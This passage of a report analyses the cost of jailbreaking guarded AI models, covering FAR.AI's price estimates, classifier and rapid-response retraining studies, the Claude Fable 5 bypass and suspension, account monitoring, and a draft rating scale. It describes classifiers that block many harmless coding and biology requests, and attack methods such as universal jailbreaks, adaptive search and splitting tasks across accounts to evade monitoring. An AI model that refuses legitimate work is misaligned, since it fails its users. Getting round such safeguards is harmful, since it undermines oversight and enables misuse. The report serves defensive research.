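On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The $58 and $278 prices are for the random search, so they leave out the advantage a skilled attacker would have.

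The jailbreak count may be too low, because the automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. They also counted about 2% of unsuccessful answers as successes. Neither error rate is large enough to explain the gap between the four models.

#### The lower limit of $14,200

Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 figure for each of the stronger models from the absence of successful attacks; nobody spent that much on a failed search. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the share of the collection that would work is probably below about 0.3% (95% confidence). An attacker choosing from the same collection would then need at least 334 attempts on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower limit in dollars.

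This limit depends on the size of the test. If Timm and colleagues had tried 2,000 random attacks without success, the limit would have been about twice as high for the same guard.

The figure is also $14,200 for biological requests to Grok and Gemini, the two weaker models. Random search found no universal jailbreak for those requests on any of the four models. The test therefore shows which models failed, but it cannot rank the ones that didn't.

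#### One jailbreak, three prices

The prices also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattack requests to Grok, averaged over all the jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding just one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably. That costs $206 if the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests, and $954 if they run the full test of 103 requests on every candidate.

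The highest price is about 40 times the lowest for the same model and subject. When Timm and colleagues changed the assumptions, Grok was still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, so the ranking of those two is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

These prices exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so the company describes them in its summary as measures of how hard an attack is to find, not as market prices.

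#### A static test of known techniques

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so the broad test that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed used only fixed attacks. They note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust systems, while adaptive ones can still improve. Kanwat's guard also did well on a long list of fixed attacks before an adaptive search defeated it on most requests.

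Anthropic's developers were already familiar with this kind of test, because in early 2025 Sharma and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on attacks that also combined known techniques. FAR.AI had tested versions of Anthropic's system too, so Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers knew about. Those fixes would improve security, but they would be little evidence of how well the system resists unfamiliar attacks.

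Newer models are not always safer than older ones. An expert-designed search found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The previous models from the two stronger companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in the test.

### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training

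All of these results describe complete systems. Besides their training data, the systems differ in how the LLM learned to refuse, which text the classifier can see, how the operator monitors users and when it closes accounts. Any of these differences could explain why one system takes more hours, queries or money to break than another.

#### Classifiers and refusal training

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of individual defences by replaying a sample of prompts from their first bounty programme. A model without refusal training or classifiers gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well to 0.5%. The starting figure was low, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the defences.

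This is good evidence that the classifiers blocked most of those attacks. But the attacks were a fixed set, and every version of the classifiers in the comparison had already been trained. The replay shows the benefit of adding a trained classifier, but it doesn't show how much including adversarial examples in the training helped.

A second test comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial examples. On attacks using techniques absent from the training data, classifiers built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku let through fewer than 5%, compared with 86% for the LLM without classifiers. They also did better than classifiers built from the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were only given instructions or examples in a prompt. Specialised training therefore made a substantial difference, at least on static tests. But the training data again mixed ordinary texts with disguised attacks, so the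 improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the adversarial examples.

#### The classifier's design and the guarded model

The bounty results for the successors don't separate the effects of training from those of design. For example, the exchange classifier had no special training, so if its lower discovery rate reflects a real improvement, the likely cause is that it sees more of the conversation.

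The guarded LLM also changed between designs. Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on their comparison of the first two designs, because the earlier work had found that the classifiers mattered most. Consistent with that, refusal training prevented only about one in eight of the harmful answers in the replay. But in the WildGuard tests, the LLM refused roughly half of the requests that had got past the guard, so an LLM's contribution varies too much between systems to ignore.

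#### Monitoring and closed accounts

Bounty participants can keep attacking after the classifier blocks them, which real users may not be able to do. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries blocked. The testers of the final design made 198,000 queries, which implies at least 9,900 blocks. If the operator had closed each account after five blocks, they would have needed about 2,000 accounts.

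The successful tester alone might have needed more than 30 accounts. At the group's average pace, 30 hours of work would produce about 3,400 queries and at least 170 blocks. The estimate is rough because that tester may have worked more slowly or triggered fewer blocks, but it suggests that account limits could add as much to an attacker's costs as a better classifier, unless new accounts are easy to get.

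According to Anthropic's web post on its public challenge, in ordinary operation the company could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the classifiers if it discovered a weakness. Bounty results therefore probably understate the cost of attacking a closely monitored service.

#### Differences between companies

Differences between companies are the hardest to attribute to one cause. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of protection. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system with ChatGPT Agent in July. Timm and colleagues recommend layers that include input and output filters, monitors of the LLM's reasoning and activations, and better training to follow the operator's instructions.

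A developer could isolate the effect of adversarial training by building two guards that differ only in whether they trained on adversarial examples. The developer would set both to the same false positive rate, assign testers to them at random, and pay the same rate for attacks on either. Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison with their story filter and found that adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took. Anthropic's bounty campaigns changed too many things at once to give an equivalent figure for a modern guard.

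## After release: bypasses, patches and repeated updates

A company that runs a safety classifier on its own servers can retrain it whenever someone finds a bypass, which gives the company a temporary advantage over attackers. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company learns of each attack and how many other attacks the same retraining stops.

### Retraining from a single attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a guard recovers after a few successful attacks, rather than seeking one that resists every attack. They ran six known jailbreak strategies against three chat models behind Llama Guard 2, an open guard. They retrained the guard on a handful of successful attacks per strategy, sometimes only one, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions of each strategy that it had not trained on.

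One attack provides very little training data, so the researchers used an LLM to write up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, covering many harmful requests. They call this proliferation. It resembles the rewriting in Anthropic's pipeline, but it starts from an attack that has just worked.

Fine-tuning the guard on the imitations together with ordinary prompts worked best of the five updating methods compared. With one observed attack per strategy, it cut the previous attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the altered versions.

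The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained on only the observed attacks, repeated to give the same amount of data, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Another method, in which an LLM wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness on altered ones.

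These tests were static, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance and nobody searched for a way past the updated guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the updating works may design attacks to get around it. Kanwat's guard had also done well on new families of attack before a score-guided search got past it on most requests.

The update barely changed how often the guard refused harmless prompts from WildChat. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to it. The guard could wrongly refuse chemists or programmers more often if their prompts differ from WildChat's.

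### Noticing a new attack

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that recognition, working with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. Their guard, built from the small language model GPT-2, flags prompts that look unlike its training data and then trains on them.

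The guard represents each prompt $x$ as a list of internal activations, $f(x)$. It compares this list with the average list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, harmless or harmful:

$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary across training prompts, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where they vary a lot. If the usual spread in one direction is 2, a deviation of 6 counts as 3. In the best version, the guard flags a prompt if the smaller of its two distances is greater than that of 99% of the training prompts.

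The detector flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. However, more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. These percentages imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 undisguised prompts, or 3.5%.

At the same rates, on a service with 10 million requests a day where 1 in 10,000 is a new kind of jailbreak, the detector would correctly flag about 955 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 350,000 other requests. If the guard were trained to treat all of these as harmful, it would learn to block anything unusual. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by updating the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A real operator would need reviewers or another model to separate the correct flags from the false ones.

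#### Speed and forgetting

The updates were fast. The guard trained on one prompt at a time and reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates per attack type, although the slowest type took 38. LlamaGuard models updated in the same way took a median of four. Even the guard's original training took 1.5 hours on one consumer GPU, so compute is unlikely to delay a patch.

A network that trains on new examples can forget old ones. To limit this, Yang and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. After the updates, the guard had a median F1 score of 85% on the undisguised prompts, compared with 80% when they retrained all the weights.

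These scores may conceal a serious false positive problem. The undisguised test set had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. If F1 treats "harmful" as the positive class, as is usual, a guard that blocked every prompt would score

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 640}{2\times 640+314}=80.3\%$$

The fully retrained guard scored between 80.0% and 80.1%, so it may have been blocking nearly everything. Even a guard that scores 85% could be blocking a large share of the harmless prompts. Either the false positive rate or a test on harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks would have shown whether the guard was overblocking.

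Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on ten attack types in turn, and it blocked every held-out attack. But they describe testing the guard on each type right after updating it on that type, so the result doesn't show whether it still blocked the first type after learning the tenth.

### What an update needs outside the laboratory

When a safety classifier misses an attack, it doesn't flag it, so the developer has to find the attack through a slower check of stored conversations or hear about it from someone else. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties and monitoring, which work best if well-meaning testers find the same weaknesses as malicious users and find them first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* similarly argues for better reporting channels between outside researchers and developers.

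The remaining steps are the same as in a round of human testing before release: confirming that the answer was harmful, retraining the guard, and testing it on older attacks and harmless traffic. A developer rushing to release a patch may skip the test on harmless traffic, especially traffic from specialists, and so miss an increase in false positives.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026 made one such update unusually public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic relied on safety classifiers, refusal training and monitoring to keep Fable 5's users from using that skill.

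On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

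The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what came before the order, though both could be true. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

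The government relaxed the controls in stages. A Commerce Department letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards, but gave no details.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. DW reports that the conditions included a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

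#### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks, so a programmer who triggers a false positive still gets help, but from a weaker model.

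Even before the update, Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. An attack that gets only slightly past the classifiers should reach content inside the margin, which is unlikely to do damage. Anthropic believes the Amazon bypass reached only this kind of content. The margin makes minor bypasses less dangerous, but it also blocks legitimate requests from programmers.

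Anthropic's announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the update. The company did not give the classifier's size, its training data, or its false positive rate before and after. It also did not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or whether testers tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. The figure is therefore most comparable to results from the easier of Peng and colleagues' two tests, which used new attacks of a kind the guard had already trained on.

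According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is an outside opinion, but Anthropic relayed it and gave no numbers. The 19 days between suspension and return are a poor measure of how long a patch takes, because they include negotiations with the government.

#### Later updates

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked and later loosened some of the model's restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked what it still blocked.

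| Update | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | new classifier aimed at the reported bypass | over 99% of attempts with that technique blocked; more harmless coding requests flagged |
| August, biology | narrower rules and new training data | about 85% fewer biology requests diverted to a weaker model |
| September, cybersecurity, in Fable 5.1 | new safeguards and a more permissive policy | 60% fewer false positives |

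These percentages don't measure accuracy alone. The August figure counts all diverted biology requests, including those the classifier was right to divert. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September improvement to a policy change that allowed users to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. The June policy treated such searches as too risky, but blocking them would now count as a mistake.

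The August update shows that retraining can reduce false positives as well as block more content. Anthropic says the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement includes no results from attackers who adapted to the new version. Without such results, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in false positives came from better distinguishing harmful from harmless content and how much from accepting more risk.

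### Could officials demand a guard that never fails?

Sacks said the administration had asked for a particular bypass to be fixed. An Axios report quoted by Willison (2026) mentioned a much harder option, ensuring that nobody can jailbreak Anthropic's models, but added that this may be impossible.

A developer can meet the narrower demand and test the result, but nobody has shown how to meet the broader one. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no company could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 eventually. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its earlier *Frontier AI Trends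 Report*. The institute also helped to test Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of it.

More than 100 security specialists replied to the government in an open letter. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that the bypass enabled only secure code review, which they did not consider offensive, and that other models could do similar work. They also wanted programmers to have these tools to fix flaws before adversaries found them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international export controls, called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided" in an interview with CyberScoop.

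The specialists' argument is about how much harm the bypass could do, and would hold even if a perfect guard were possible. It is strongest for work that both attackers and defenders need to do, such as finding flaws in code. It would be much weaker for a bypass that gave novices detailed weapon instructions, because few people have a legitimate use for them.

### Watching accounts as well as requests

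If an operator only blocks individual requests, an attacker can keep trying. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by the company Gray Swan. Operators can respond by looking for patterns across many requests and closing suspicious accounts.

Repeated blocks can be strong evidence against a user, even though a single block is weak evidence. Suppose the operator closes an account after five blocks in 1,000 requests, and the guard blocks 0.05% of an ordinary user's harmless requests. That user would average 0.5 blocks per 1,000 requests, and if the blocks are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.017%. An attacker who has 5% of requests blocked would average 50 blocks and almost certainly lose the account.

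However, some harmless users are blocked more often than others. The first Constitutional Classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations in WildChat. At that rate, an honest chemist could expect 34 blocks per 1,000 requests and would be almost as certain as an attacker to lose the account. Operators therefore need people to review suspicious accounts, or a separate arrangement for verified specialists. Anthropic has set up an access programme for biology.

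Closing accounts adds to an attacker's costs by

$$\text{account cost}=\frac{\text{number of blocked requests}}{\text{blocks allowed per account}}\times\text{price of a new account}$$

With a limit of five blocks per account, the bounty testers of Anthropic's final design would have needed about 2,000 accounts. These would have cost about $40,000 at $20 each, or $2,000 at $1 each. A large organisation may be able to get accounts easily. Techzine mentions allegations that Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit Claude accounts to copy the model's abilities.

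Monitoring can also catch users who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, if the operator can link the accounts they use. But this requires keeping records. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this policy hurt its relationship with customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the model without data retention until a new system becomes available that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls.

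### What delay is worth

Frequent patches can protect users even if attackers always find another way in. Suppose an attacker needs $S$ days on average to find a bypass, and the developer needs $R$ days to discover and close it. If the attacker then has to start again, the share of time during which the attacker has a working bypass is

$$\frac{R}{S+R}$$

With $S=30$ days and $R=3$ days, the share is about 9%. Doubling the search time to 60 days through adversarial training or halving the repair time to 1.5 days would each cut the share to 4.8%. Faster repairs can therefore help as much as a guard that is harder to bypass. But if the attacker keeps a bypass secret and the developer never notices it, $R$ can grow without limit.

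The harm an attacker can do in that time matters as much as the share. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs sustained access. A novice who needs a long series of answers may lose access halfway through. A patch the next day would come too late if a single answer could do great damage.

Delay can also help people outside the AI company if they use the time to prepare, so a guard can be useful without lasting forever. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. If a guard extends that period by six months, software companies have six more months to fix flaws, and governments have longer to prepare for other threats. Anthropic's early release of Mythos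 5 to defensive partners follows the same logic.

#### When attackers can go elsewhere

The length of the buffer depends on every system with the dangerous capability, because attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this point about the large differences FAR.AI found between companies. If Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 could give equally useful help with an attack, adding $10,000 to the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 would delay almost nobody, since a universal jailbreak of Grok cost an average of $58 to find. A better guard on Fable 5 delays only attackers who need help that systems with weaker safeguards can't provide.

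Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit the delay further. Their developers can't patch copies that people already have, and no operator monitors users' accounts. A Techzine commentator notes that people can already run versions with the safeguards removed, and guesses that models as capable as Mythos will be available in this form within a few years. The delay will shrink as open models catch up.

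This complicates Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. If Kimi K2.7, an open-source model, could find the same vulnerabilities, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Fixing the bypass therefore probably gave defenders very little extra time, and it made the model less useful to honest programmers. Blocking harmless requests by mistake is easier to justify when the capability is hard to get elsewhere.

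### A draft scale for rating jailbreaks

Developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the Fable 5 bypass was. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes them as follows.

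| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no improvement on existing tools and models | help similar to that of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for one action or target | works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | an expert has to guide it | a novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | requires very heavy spending on model use, special access or specialised infrastructure | anyone can look it up and use it |

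The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, within limits set by the capability gain. On Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass offered no gain over other models, so it would get a low rating however easy it was to find. An official who disagreed about the gain would reach a different rating, but the scale would at least make the source of the disagreement clear.

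Ease of discovery is the score that comes closest to measuring the effort an attack takes, but it measures how hard a technique is to obtain now. If an expert spends 500 hours finding an attack and then publishes it, the score can jump from 0 to 3 without any change in the guard. An operator needs to know about that jump to decide how quickly to patch, but the score doesn't record how long the attack took to find, which a researcher needs to know to judge whether adversarial training made the guard harder to break.

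SecurityBrief UK reports that a draft Anthropic published in July includes a similar measure. The draft distinguishes between techniques that are already public, techniques that ordinary red-teaming can find, and techniques that require specialist work.

The Forum's scale is also unsuitable for comparing guards over several years. It measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 because other models had improved. The scale is still a draft. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.
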